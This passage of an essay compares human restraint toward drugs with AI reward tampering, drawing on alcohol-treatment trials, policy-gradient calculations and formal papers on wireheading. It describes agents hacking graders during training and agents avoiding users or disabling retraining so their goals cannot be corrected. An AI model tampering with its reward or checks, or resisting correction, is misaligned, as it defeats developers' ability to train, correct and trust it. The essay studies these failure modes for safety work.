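Disulfiram, a drug prescribed for alcoholism since the 1950s, imitates the slow variant by blocking the breakdown of acetaldehyde. According to *A Tragedy of Errors*, a 2025 review of alcohol treatments, disulfiram has worked mainly in open trials, where patients know which pill they are taking, and has not beaten a placebo in blinded trials, where they don't. *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues, 2014) suggests that this is because every patient in a blinded trial has reason to fear a reaction to alcohol, so the threat affects both groups equally.

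Disulfiram therefore seems to restrain patients through fear of a penalty, which they can remove by not taking the pill. Brewer and Streel (2025), in *Disulfiram Treatment for Alcohol Abuse*, consider careful supervision crucial and mention research on how some patients evade or sabotage the treatment.

Semaglutide, a medicine for diabetes and obesity, involves no such threat. It imitates GLP-1, which the body makes in the gut and in parts of the brain involved in reward. In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) gave weekly injections of semaglutide or salt water to 108 people with obesity who wanted help with their drinking. Participants wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones so that they wouldn't know which injection they received. Both groups also had talking therapy, with an average of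 6.8 sessions in one and 6.6 in the other, so extra persuasion cannot explain any difference between them.

After 26 weeks, the share of days with heavy drinking had fallen by 41.1 percentage points in the semaglutide group and 26.4 in the placebo group. Allowing for differences at the start, the drug's effect was 13.7 points, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 22.0. Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo.

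The placebo group's reported improvement was almost two-thirds as large as the semaglutide group's. Motivation and therapy may explain some of it, but some may not have been real, because a blood marker of drinking fell in the semaglutide group and did not change on average in the placebo group. Nausea affected 57 per cent of people on semaglutide and 7 per cent on placebo, which could have revealed who was taking the drug or made alcohol less appealing. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is unlikely to explain the result because it was mostly temporary. They cannot rule out that people drank less because alcohol contains calories.

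Other trials have had mixed results. Klausen's group found no overall reduction in heavy drinking days in an earlier trial of exenatide, a related drug, although an exploratory analysis suggested a benefit in people with obesity. Only 58 of the 127 patients completed that trial, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*, a 2026 review. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, a 2025 trial in 48 people who were not seeking treatment, found less craving and fewer drinks on drinking days. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026), a university news release, reports fewer heavy drinking days with a tablet form. Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, describes what may be the same trial and adds that it missed its main target because participants drank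 less heavily but just as often.

These trials suggest that a medicine can reduce drinking without changing what people think about alcohol. But the participants were heavy drinkers, and the argument from restraint is mainly about people who never start. Someone who refuses heroin for her daughter's sake may have no craving that a medicine could reduce.

A better test would be to stop the injections and track drinking afterward. Drinking should return if semaglutide alone was suppressing the craving, but it might stay lower if patients had developed new habits or priorities. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that the Copenhagen team collected no data on drinking after the trial ended.

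### Rich food and films

Perhaps people refuse only the dangerous forms of direct reward, in which case their restraint might largely disappear once wireheading became safe. Tomasik mentions junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control as ways of satisfying human drives without improving survival, and a friend of his thinks society is moving somewhat towards wireheading. The reader who listed the risks of drugs thought delicious food was a better human example, because it is legal, respectable and everywhere.

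Turner called this a good but weak point that made him slightly more inclined to think an AI would care a lot about reward for its own sake. He replied that many people, including himself, do not care very much about delicious food, and that few make it the main purpose of their lives. The reader answered that fullness limits how much anyone can enjoy eating, but conceded that few people make themselves vomit to eat more. This slightly supports Turner's argument, although vomiting is unpleasant enough to deter people by itself.

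People also seek out semaglutide, which reduces appetite. Five of the 14 people who left the placebo group in Klausen and colleagues' trial did so because they had obtained a semaglutide prescription. Someone who wanted the pleasure of eating above all else should avoid such a drug. This is only modest evidence against reward-seeking, because a patient reward-seeker might take the drug to improve their health.

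Rich food, like Turner's pizza, is also a poor match for wireheading, because it leaves the reward channel intact. Ainslie would sort these cases differently, saying that a source of reward has hijacked someone only if it creates a temporary preference. A man who swears off crisps every morning and eats them every night has such a preference, but a woman who plans a trip to the cinema a week ahead and is still glad of it a week later does not. By this criterion, the objection applies to some snacking but to few trips to the cinema.

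Alcohol is a more worrying example because it acts on the brain chemically and is widely accepted. Nearly half of the Chinese men without the slow variant drank in most weeks, and those regular drinkers averaged 303 grams of alcohol a week, or a little over four drinks a day. Many people will evidently take a drug regularly when their bodies tolerate it and the people around them approve. This does not show that they want reward above everything else, but it makes their refusal of heroin weaker evidence that their values protect them.

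### What an AI would need

If people avoid drugs mainly because of illness, police and price, their restraint gives little reason to expect the same of AI. The rubbish robot can overwrite the memory cell that holds its points without falling ill or paying anyone. Developers could monitor the cell and penalise tampering, but experience with disulfiram suggests that restraint based on punishment may last only as long as the threat is credible. Turner's reader recommended training more capable agents to be more risk-averse, because even a few powerful AIs that disempowered humanity to wirehead would be too many.

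If people abstain because of evolved patches, developers would have to build something similar. Diminishing returns are easy to program. The robot could earn ten points for the first can each hour, then half as many for each can as for the one before. The tenth can would earn only 0.02 points, so the robot would gain little from binning the same can all day, but it would also gain little from cleaning a very dirty office. The patch would sit in the code that turns sensor readings into points, so a robot that wrote directly to the memory cell would bypass it. Fullness has the same weakness in people, because it limits the reward from food but would not limit the reward from a wire in the brain.

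The alcohol flush suggests a stronger design, in which the forbidden reward triggers a separate penalty. This would work in the robot only if the robot could not also overwrite the penalty signal. Developers could also copy natural selection more directly by discarding designs that tamper during tests. This would be one way to shape the agent from outside, as the reader who wrote to Byrnes proposed, but it would remove only the kinds of tampering the tests detected.

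If people abstain because of learned values, similar restraint might arise in a trained agent without anyone designing it. The robot would need to care about clean floors before it discovered what the memory cell could do. The evidence from alcohol is consistent with this, since the gene explains only a small part of people's restraint. But if human values depend on innate drives such as love of one's children, ordinary training on points for cans might not produce values strong enough to outweigh the appeal of the memory cell.

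## Late access to the reward channel

People usually encounter strong drugs only after years of ordinary rewards have made them care about other things. A woman who is offered heroin weighs the offer against her attachments to her sister, her work and her dog. A newborn with a supply of heroin would have no such attachments. If timing explains much of human restraint, an AI that can reach its reward channel from the start of training may show no restraint.

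In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner considers an AI that presses its reward button while exploring early in training, and so becomes more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it. In a footnote, he says that parents should keep cocaine out of the crib for much the same reason. He expects an AI to learn to value things like putting rubbish away before it learns to value reward, so the delay should give those values time to form.

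One contributor to *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Numenta, compares having a family with stimulating one's own brain through a wire. Parents would be horrified to neglect their children for the wire, but someone already addicted to it might be just as horrified to give it up for a family. Both activities produce reward, so which one a person defends depends on which came first. The contributor predicts that a "baby" AI with easy access to its reward channel would try it immediately and then do little else, but says only "maybe, maybe not" about an "adult" AI that gained access after becoming intelligent and self-aware.

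The contributor gives the example of an AI that developers train to earn money. Early on, it learns that reward follows earning money. Much later, it works out that reward is also a number at a particular memory address. Both theories fit all its experience, but they imply opposite choices about whether to overwrite the number. Because earning money already predicts the reward, the memory address gains no value, like the second cue in Kamin's experiments with rats. The AI would start to value the address only after the number had changed independently of the money. For that to happen, the AI would normally have to tamper with the number first, which it has no wish to do. But it might change the number by mistake or out of curiosity, or a cosmic ray might flip a bit.

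Policy-gradient training can have a similar effect. In the earlier calculation for the rubbish robot's gripper, one reward added 0.27 to the weight of each active input. If an input first became active when the robot already gripped with probability 0.999, the same reward would add only 0.001. A concept the robot learns after mastering its job would therefore gain little weight from each reward.

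### How long a rare press takes to win

Suppose the robot has two options in each episode. It can bin a can for 10 points or press the button for 19. A *softmax* policy gives each option an adjustable score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. Exact policy gradient averages over both options instead of trying one. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update:

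change in score = learning rate × probability of the option × (its reward − the average reward)

The score for pressing always rises, but it rises slowly while the robot rarely presses. Let p be the probability of pressing. With a learning rate of 1, the score for pressing rises at the rate 9p(1 − p) and the score for binning falls at the same rate. The log-odds of pressing, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), therefore change at the rate

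dL/dt = 18p(1 − p)

If p starts at a small value, the robot takes roughly 1/(18p) time units, each roughly one update, before it presses half the time. That is about 56 units for a starting p of 0.001 and about 56,000 for 0.000001.

Most of that time passes without visible change. If the robot starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of pressing, it needs about 50 units to reach 1 per cent and only six more to reach 50 per cent. If it starts with a one-in-a-million chance, it still presses only about once in 100,000 episodes after 50,000 units. A developer who ran 10,000 trials at that point would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any presses, although the robot would switch to pressing within about another 5,600 units.

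Real training usually samples actions, and then luck matters more. With p at 0.000001, the chance of at least one press in 10,000 episodes is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

In the other 99 per cent of runs, training ends before the robot ever presses the button, so the extra points cannot influence it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of failed training runs, describes the same obstacle in methods that compare several attempts at a task, where the update is zero if every attempt earns the same reward. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical case in which the company wanted its language model to decline questions it could not answer. The model rarely declined anything, so the company had to teach it from examples before reward could strengthen the behaviour.

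The effect of a press depends on the size of the learning step. If the trainer subtracts the average reward and uses a learning rate of 1, one press raises the log-odds of pressing by about 18, from −13.8 to 4.2, and the robot then presses 98.5 per cent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.01, one press makes another only about a fifth more likely. A person's first dose of a strong drug may fall between these cases, since most users do not become dependent but some quickly do.

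Late access can thus delay the switch until after training ends, but wouldn't prevent it if training continued forever. Mei and colleagues prove that exact softmax policy gradient approaches the best option from any starting point, provided each option has its own score. The gap between the policy's expected reward and the best option's eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, but a bad starting point can delay this for a very long time.

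Mei and Osband (2026) illustrate this in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* with three options worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. For the robot, these could be pressing the button, binning cans and standing idle. If it starts by pressing 5 per cent of the time, binning 1 per cent and idling 94 per cent, the policy quickly converges on pressing. If the shares for pressing and binning are swapped, binning takes over first, and they report that training needs more than 7,000 updates to escape from it. Bad alternatives such as idling pull down the average reward, which makes binning look good, and because the robot bins more often than it presses, the score for binning grows fast. Something similar may happen to a person with a decent job and a family, whose ordinary successes make them less and less likely to choose a drug even though it is no less rewarding.

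The guarantee can fail when options share adjustable settings, as they do in a neural network. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) constructs such a case, in which the policy never settles on the best option from some starting points. Developers can also penalise a model for drifting away from its starting behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of training. The ideal final policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the reward and β sets the weight of reward relative to the penalty. If β is 1 and pressing the button earns 9 more points of reward than not pressing it, a robot that starts by pressing once in a thousand episodes ends up pressing in 89 per cent of them. One that starts at once in a million ends up at 0.8 per cent and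 stays there. A low enough starting probability can therefore protect the robot permanently, but RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty so that the models would learn more. The calculation also leaves out an agent that avoids the button because it foresees the effect of pressing it.

### Age at first drink

If attachments protect people from dependence, those who first use a drug earlier in life, when they have fewer attachments, should become dependent more often, and on average they do. *Does Parental Alcohol Use Influence Children's Age at First Alcohol Intake?* cites studies in which people who began drinking at 14 or younger were about four times as likely to become dependent on alcohol as people who began at 20 or older.

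*Polysubstance use disorders among US adults*, which analyses data from 92,233 people, finds a similar pattern for drugs in general. In the past year, 33.7 per cent of those who first used any substance before 18 had at least one substance use disorder. The figure was 16.8 per cent for those who began between 18 and 20, and 9.1 per cent for those who began between 21 and 29. Two or more disorders affected 9.7 per cent of those who began before 18 but only 0.9 per cent of those who began at 30 or later, and adjusting for age and sex made little difference.

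Adults may misremember when they started drinking. Tuuli Pitkänen avoided much of this problem by following people over time. According to *Severity of alcoholism in Indian males*, she found that those who began before 14 drank more as adults than those who began at 18 or later.

Early drinking might still be a marker of risk rather than a cause. In a hypothetical population, half the children come from high-risk families and half from low-risk families. In the high-risk group, 80 per cent start drinking early, and 50 per cent become dependent regardless of when they start. In the low-risk group, 20 per cent start early, and 5 per cent become dependent regardless of when they start. The rate of dependence is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5, or 41 per cent, among early starters and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5, or 14 per cent, among late starters. Early starters are almost three times as likely to become dependent,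 even though delaying a child's first drink would not change that child's risk of dependence.

*The Impact of a Family History of Alcoholism* partly tests this using a national American survey. Early drinking predicted dependence in people with and without alcoholic relatives, so it is more than a sign of family history. But family history is a crude measure of what relatives share, and the survey could not show why early drinkers fared worse. *Age at First Use of Alcohol and Risk of Heavy Alcohol Use* also says the causal mechanism is not fully understood, although an earlier Australian analysis found that the link between early drinking and heavier drinking persisted among people in good health with little psychological distress.

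Twins provide a better comparison because they share a home and either all or about half of the genes that vary between people. If early drinking causes dependence, a twin who starts at 14 should be at greater risk than a co-twin who starts at 19. If early drinking only reflects what the twins share, their risks should be similar. *A prospective co-twin control analysis of internalizing and externalizing pathways* uses this reasoning to examine whether mental health problems cause substance problems. *Severity of alcoholism in Indian males* reports that Prescott and Kendler compared identical and fraternal twins to study age at first drink, and concluded that delaying it would not prevent severe alcoholism.

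Other twin research makes shared risk plausible. *Generalized genetic liability to substance use disorders* reports that genes account for between 30 and 80 per cent of the differences between people in their risk of these disorders, and that much of the genetic risk is common to several drugs. Starting to drink seems to have somewhat different causes. *A Developmental Behavior-Genetic Perspective on Alcoholism Risk* describes it as running strongly in families but being only modestly heritable. In one study of elderly American twins, shared environment accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in alcohol use. A household where alcohol is always available could encourage both early drinking and later drinking problems.

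This weakens the timing argument for teenagers, since timing itself may explain little of the fourfold difference. The argument about infants still holds, because a 14-year-old already has friends, a family and over a decade of ordinary rewards, so nobody in these comparisons resembles Turner's baby with cocaine in the crib. A later start also doesn't guarantee safety. *Does Parental Alcohol Use Influence Children's Age at First Alcohol Intake?* reports that among patients with alcohol dependence, about two-thirds of the men and more than four-fifths of the women had begun drinking after 14.

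### A language model's first graded tasks

A language model is partly like the baby and partly like the adult. It can encounter a flawed grader in its first rewarded episode, before reward has strengthened any better habit, but it already has dispositions from pretraining. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse those dispositions. Exploiting a flawed grader is specification gaming, a milder temptation than a reward button, but the two-option calculation still applies because it requires only that one option earns more reward than the other.

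In July 2026, the research group Geodesic published toy models of this situation. In one, a model can attempt tasks faithfully, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, or hack them, which always works. A third option earns nothing. If hacking and faithful work are equally likely before reinforcement learning, the model learns to hack. If hacking starts out much rarer, the model learns faithful work first, then switches to hacking if training goes on long enough.

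The advantage of hacking here is only 0.2, so the delay is long. With a learning rate of 1, an advantage of d and an initial hacking probability of p, the switch takes roughly 1/(2dp) time units. A model that has learned faithful work and hacks once in a thousand attempts would need about 2,500 units to switch, compared with 56 for the robot, whose advantage is 9 points. When Geodesic used sampled attempts instead of exact gradients, runs from the same starting point ended differently. Some starting points that seemed safe under the exact calculation occasionally led to hacking, because the model happened to hack early and the reward reinforced it.

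Another toy model compares two motives, one aligned and one misaligned, that produce equally successful behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever is more common at the start grows relative to the other, and the training scores don't show which one that is. If the aligned motive starts out more common, it could stay that way indefinitely, since reward never favours the alternative. That is encouraging if a model begins by working for the user and the grader cannot be fooled. Once fooling the grader earns more reward, a motive that leads the model to look for ways to do so has an advantage, and the result resembles the hacking case.

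Geodesic cautions that these models, which have one task, a handful of options and a particular kind of policy, do not prove that language models behave the same way. Real training provides some evidence, however. Reflection AI used an equation of the same form as the robot's, in which a behaviour's growth depends on how common it is and how much better it scores than the alternatives. Using measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, the company predicted whether unwanted behaviours would grow or shrink. A related equation for total reward, with one constant fitted to a single run, predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for a simpler method based only on the best results the model could already reach. The unwanted behaviours included things like unnecessary formatting, so this is only indirect evidence about reward-seeking.

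A model's starting probability of earning reward may also not be enough to predict the result of training. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), two models had the same 92.68 per cent chance of finding at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, yet one scored 1.85 points higher after reinforcement learning. The rest of what a model has learned evidently affects how it responds to reward.

Training with reward can quickly erode careful habits that a model has already learned. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), researchers used examples to teach a model a careful procedure for handling prescription refill requests, then trained it further with reward. Two versions of this training cut the average number of questions it asked from 2.8 to 1.3 and 1.6. Asking fewer questions earned more reward overall, and the model's overall score ended above that of the original,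 untrained model. But its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032 and 0.043, below the untrained model's 0.151.

For developers, keeping the button away mostly means fixing the graders. A commenter on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* recommends making sure that no training task is hackable, or at least labelling the tasks that are. Reflection AI checked that some of its tasks gave no reward when the model did nothing and full reward for a known correct solution, but its models still found flaws. In an early version of its conversation training, scores peaked and then collapsed as the model exploited the system judging it. When developers remove a flaw before training, they don't have to rely on the model's good start to prevent that exploit, because training won't favor an exploit that earns no more than honest work,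 however long training lasts.

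## Foresight and the choice not to try a drug

The robot that seldom pressed its button could not predict what pressing would do to it, and it kept putting cans in the bin only because that effect was delayed. A person offered cocaine usually knows something about how the drug could change them, and can refuse it for that reason.

### How people judge a drug they have never tried

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. By his account, when he considers taking some, his brain evaluates the plan with his current value function, which has not learned to rate cocaine highly. Taking cocaine would raise that rating, but only after he had made the decision.

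He is confident that cocaine would give him very intense feelings, yet imagining taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. He thinks this is because credit assignment responds strongly to feelings a person has had and only weakly to hearsay or papers about how cocaine acts on the brain. He points out that people become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it.

After that the judgement could reverse, as it did for the agent that picked blueberries, only faster. Suppose a person rates an evening with friends at 8 and untried cocaine at 0, and each dose delivers a reward of 50. With a learning rate of 0.1, his rating for cocaine rises to 5 after one dose and 9.5 after two, which puts it above the evening with friends. With a learning rate of 0.2, one dose is enough. If he dreads what cocaine would do to his family and starts from −10, the rating takes four doses to pass 8 at the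 lower learning rate. In all three cases he declines the first dose, even if he can calculate how his ratings would change.

Unlike Byrnes's indifference, Hibbard's refusal of methamphetamine relies on foresight. He predicts that if he took the drug he would no longer care about his wife, and he counts this against taking it because he judges that future by his present motives. An indifferent person has no particular reason to refuse, so curiosity or an insistent friend might lead him to take a first dose.

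The claim about hearsay rests on introspection and is incomplete. Some people try a drug because their friends praise it, so a description must sometimes change a person's value function before they take any of the drug. The size of that change matters a good deal for machines.

### Two planners with the same forecast

Two hypothetical planners share the same accurate model of the world. It predicts a reward of 8 a day from ordinary life and 50 a day from a certain drug for as long as they take it. The *values planner* scores each future by what it cares about now, giving 5 points for time with its sister, 3 for its work and 1 for intense feelings. The *reward planner* scores each future by the predicted reward.

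| | Refuse the drug | Take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward both predict** | 8 a day | 50 a day |
| **What else both predict** | Keeps its sister and its work | Loses both and stops missing them |
| **Values planner's score** | 8 | 1 |
| **Reward planner's score** | 8 | 50 |

The values planner refuses the drug and the reward planner accepts it, though both foresee the addiction equally well. A better forecast would therefore not reduce their disagreement. Foresight leads a planner to refuse the drug only if the planner already cares about something the drug would destroy.

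The values planner is also not making a mistake that it would correct if it were cleverer. Byrnes makes this point about the button-loving agent that traces the wire to its own reward circuit. The agent prefers not to short the wire, because doing so would end what it considers the best thing in the world and brainwash it into not caring. Nothing it could learn about the wire would show this preference to be mistaken.

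Most people probably fall somewhere between the planners, since Byrnes suspects that nearly everyone wants more reward when all else is equal. Suppose a mixed planner gives a weight w to predicted reward and 1 − w to its present values. Refusing scores 8 whatever w is, and taking the drug scores

(1 − w) × 1 + w × 50 = 1 + 49w

so the planner accepts once w exceeds one-seventh. If a machine could set its own reward to 1,000 a day, a weight of 0.7 per cent would be enough. A mild interest in reward that does little harm in a person could therefore decide the matter for an agent facing a much larger temptation, unless large rewards count for progressively less.

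The example separates the planners only because its drug goes on paying 50. Both might refuse heroin, whose reward fades.

### Which planner training might produce

Developers don't write either planner into a language model, so any planner it has comes from training. One researcher who studied dopamine and human decision-making expects capable model-based learners to be reward planners. He thinks people already optimise reward but do it badly. In his view, people considering Nozick's experience machine picture a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each seems. The suffering of the family they would leave behind is so vivid that it outweighs everything else. Someone who calculated better would give that suffering its proper weight and might well enter the machine.

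If he is right, better foresight should weaken restraint, and the people who forecast most accurately should want the machine most. He offers this as theory and knows of no experiment that directly tests whether people optimise reward.

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, makes a different argument in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Suppose developers give an agent a series of unfamiliar video games and let it play each one fifty times. To do well, the agent must treat the reward as evidence of success, experiment to find out what produces it, and then do that. Cohen calls this deliberately optimising reward. An agent that has learned this strategy in games should at least consider it elsewhere, and Cohen expects it to find that the strategy works there too.

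People are an awkward case for Cohen because they will chase the score in a game but show little interest in dopamine. Like Christiano, he replies that people are not pure reinforcement learners. They feel attracted to others before anyone has touched them romantically, so they cannot have learned the desire from past rewards. He suspects that other instincts cancel the appeal of shortcuts to dopamine, which would explain why chewing food and spitting it out when full seems disgusting and pointless. Attraction is good evidence that some desires are innate. The cancelling instincts are a guess, and if they exist, they give little protection to people who are already addicted.

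His video-game argument also requires the agent to see its reward while it can still act on it. A player sees the score on the screen, but a language model typically finishes its answer before the training program computes a reward, and it may never see that reward. The model could still infer what the grader rewards, but that is harder than reading a score.

Byrnes thinks the brain is roughly a values planner with another process attached, which keeps adjusting the values towards reward. If that process finished, the value function would predict reward perfectly, even for a drug the person had never tried, and the values planner would choose exactly as the reward planner does. Without it, the values would stay random and useless. On this account, human restraint depends on experience not yet having brought values fully in line with reward.

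An AI might tamper with its reward without needing the equivalent of a first dose. A network rewarded for millions of tasks described in words might predict, from a description alone, that a plan to tamper would score highly. If such predictions steered its choices, it would tamper at the first opportunity.

### Formal results and the assumption people break

Mathematical work on wireheading usually specifies how an agent scores its options, then derives what the agent will do. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical learner that considers every computable explanation of its experience and that no real computer could run. Everything an agent observes passes through a "delusion box", which the agent can reprogram at will. One of their agents values only the reward it observes, which ranges from 0 to 1, and it can program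 the box to report a reward of 1 forever.

Let P be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and r̄ the reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

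If ordinary life brings a reward of 8 out of a possible 50, then r̄ is 0.16 and the agent needs to be about 54 per cent confident. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach that confidence.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not keep it from using the box if the goal refers only to observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the box to forge the observations that count as success. A third agent, which values correct predictions, uses it to make its inputs predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from forged observations.

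Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent to a human drug user, but note that the agent can still reason and receive information. They also consider a version where the environment can rewrite the agent's code, and argue that under certain conditions the best reward agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Its reward is already at the maximum, so it only has to make sure nothing interferes, whereas few human addicts are this careful about protecting themselves.

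These results depend on the assumption that the agent values only what it observes, which is not true of people. Hibbard, for example, wants his wife to be well, and a report that she was well would not satisfy him if he knew beforehand that it would be forged.

Treating reward as evidence about something else does not by itself remove the temptation to tamper with the reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program that must learn from reward which positions are good. The program assigns a two-thirds chance that a losing position is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. Losing is worth −1/3 on average, so the program ought to avoid it. But suppose it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. That report would shift all of its probability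 to losing being worth 1, and because the program can predict this shift, it values the plan at 1. A drinker who takes the pleasure of a third glass as proof that the evening was well spent is reasoning in much the same way.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the program to actions that satisfy

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to. B is the probability that the program will observe r, and C is the probability that s is really worth r. Rigging the sensor makes an observed reward of 1 certain, while the chance that losing is worth 1 is only a third, so the rule forbids it. Once only permitted actions remain, the observed reward drops out of the formula for a plan's value, and the program prefers the neutral position.

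The proof assumes that B and C agree wherever nobody has tampered, and that at least one action is permitted. It covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. They also tried the idea in a toy model with 20 states. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state that gave a false reward of 3, the maximum, whereas under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states that gave the true reward.

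Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) are less hopeful about agents that learn their goals from what they observe. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, they describe a developer who sends an agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

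Even a faint suspicion of this kind could make tampering worth a try. Suppose the rubbish robot has 100 days left and earns 8 a day by cleaning. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that writing 50 into its memory cell each day would count as success just as well. If it spends one day finding out, it can expect

0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 792 ≈ 834

compared with 800 for cleaning throughout. The experiment pays as long as the robot puts the chance above about 1 in 500, provided that a failed attempt costs it only one day's reward.

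According to Cohen's essay, the paper's argument that such agents would be lethal depends on six assumptions. Cohen gives a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by careless developers would violate at least one of them, an estimate he calls deliberately optimistic. The first assumption is that an advanced agent will be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its environment works. A reader of the essay gave the example of a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, and who refuses them because they would draw him away from things like seeing others smile. The monk has the hypothesis that Cohen and colleagues worry about, but unlike their agent, he doesn't treat reward as information about a goal he has yet to discover.

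### Judging by the current reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse agents closer to the values planner. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2007 that an agent able to rewrite its own code should judge simulated futures by its current reward function. A standard agent choosing at time k adds up the rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t and Θₜ is the reward function at that time. Schmidhuber's agent instead adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), using the reward function it has when it chooses, so increasing the rewards that a later function would give does not increase its total.

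They illustrate the difference with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. The agent can correct it by visiting the user or change it by stepping on certain tiles.

| How the agent scores its plans | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will observe | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
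| By its current function, expecting its later self to follow any new one | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| By its current function, as if its later self will follow it too | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
| By its best guess at what the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, if it trusts the correction |

Hibbard resembles the agent that avoids the user, because he expects his later self to act on changed motives and tries to prevent the change. Someone who plans to take cocaine on Saturday and be back at work on Monday, without considering that he might want more, plans as if his later self will share his present goals. Planning this way makes an AI easy to correct, but it also makes it easy for a person to become addicted.

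Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that certain variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent actually takes, may naturally take a future change of goal into account. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, may naturally ignore such a change.

The results for agents that use their current reward function depend on two assumptions. The reward function must not affect the world directly, and it must score the state of the world the same way regardless of which reward function is in force at the time. The results for agents that expect their later selves to change also require that the function give no information about what will happen next. People violate the first assumption, since others can often tell what someone wants and treat them accordingly. For example, a father might try to rid himself of a craving because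 a court would otherwise keep him from his children, which is a reason to change his desires that has nothing to do with reward.

### Choosing not to find out

You can normally find out whether you like an unfamiliar food by trying it, at little risk. Heroin is a poor candidate for this kind of experiment because the dose may alter the person who has to judge the result. Byrnes thinks the same is true of wireheading.

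Somebody who refuses every unfamiliar medicine for fear of addiction may miss one that would help. Ring and Orseau illustrate the same risk with their survival agent. In one environment, a certain action deletes the agent's program for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never tries the action again. If the action later becomes harmless, or even useful, the agent won't detect the change.

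Refusing a drug also requires control over what one tries, which a language model in training mostly lacks. Developers choose its prompts, and the training program often picks its outputs partly at random. The model can still avoid tampering within an episode, but it doesn't control how the program then updates it.

Suppose the training program has a model attempt one task eight times and scores each attempt by its reward minus the average reward. Seven attempts are honest and fail, earning 0, while one tampers with the grader and earns 1. The average is 1/8, so the tampering attempt scores +7/8 and each honest attempt scores −1/8. The update makes tampering more likely and honesty less likely, although seven of the eight attempts abstained from tampering. If all eight had failed honestly, every score would have been 0 and the update would have changed nothing. Abstaining in this kind of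 training therefore protects the model only if it is nearly unanimous. Turning down cocaine protects a person more easily, because a person's brain doesn't learn from the doses other people take.

The formal results don't show how much of this protection remains in practice. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns while it acts in the world. They expect many of their conclusions to apply in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details to future work.

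### When the defence protects the wrong goals

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes compares the process that adjusts an agent's values to a little demon that edits its desires. The demon follows rules of thumb and doesn't understand the world. Byrnes expects that an agent that finds out about the demon will, by default, sabotage it to preserve its own goals.

He recognises the same attitude in himself, at least about things that matter. He wouldn't mind if his brain gradually came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children.

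This defence protects bad goals as well as good ones. In the grid, the agent that avoids the user protects a mistaken goal and keeps gathering rocks that nobody wants. If the rubbish robot had learned to care only about cans, in an office that also needed its bottles cleared, it would avoid retraining much as Hibbard avoids methamphetamine. Everitt and Hutter mention an extreme case in which an agent foresees that learning will change its goals and rewrites its own code so that it can no longer learn.

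A developer who relied on foresight to prevent wireheading would therefore need to get the agent's values right before the agent could defend them. Those values would have to form early, while the developer still had little evidence of what they were.

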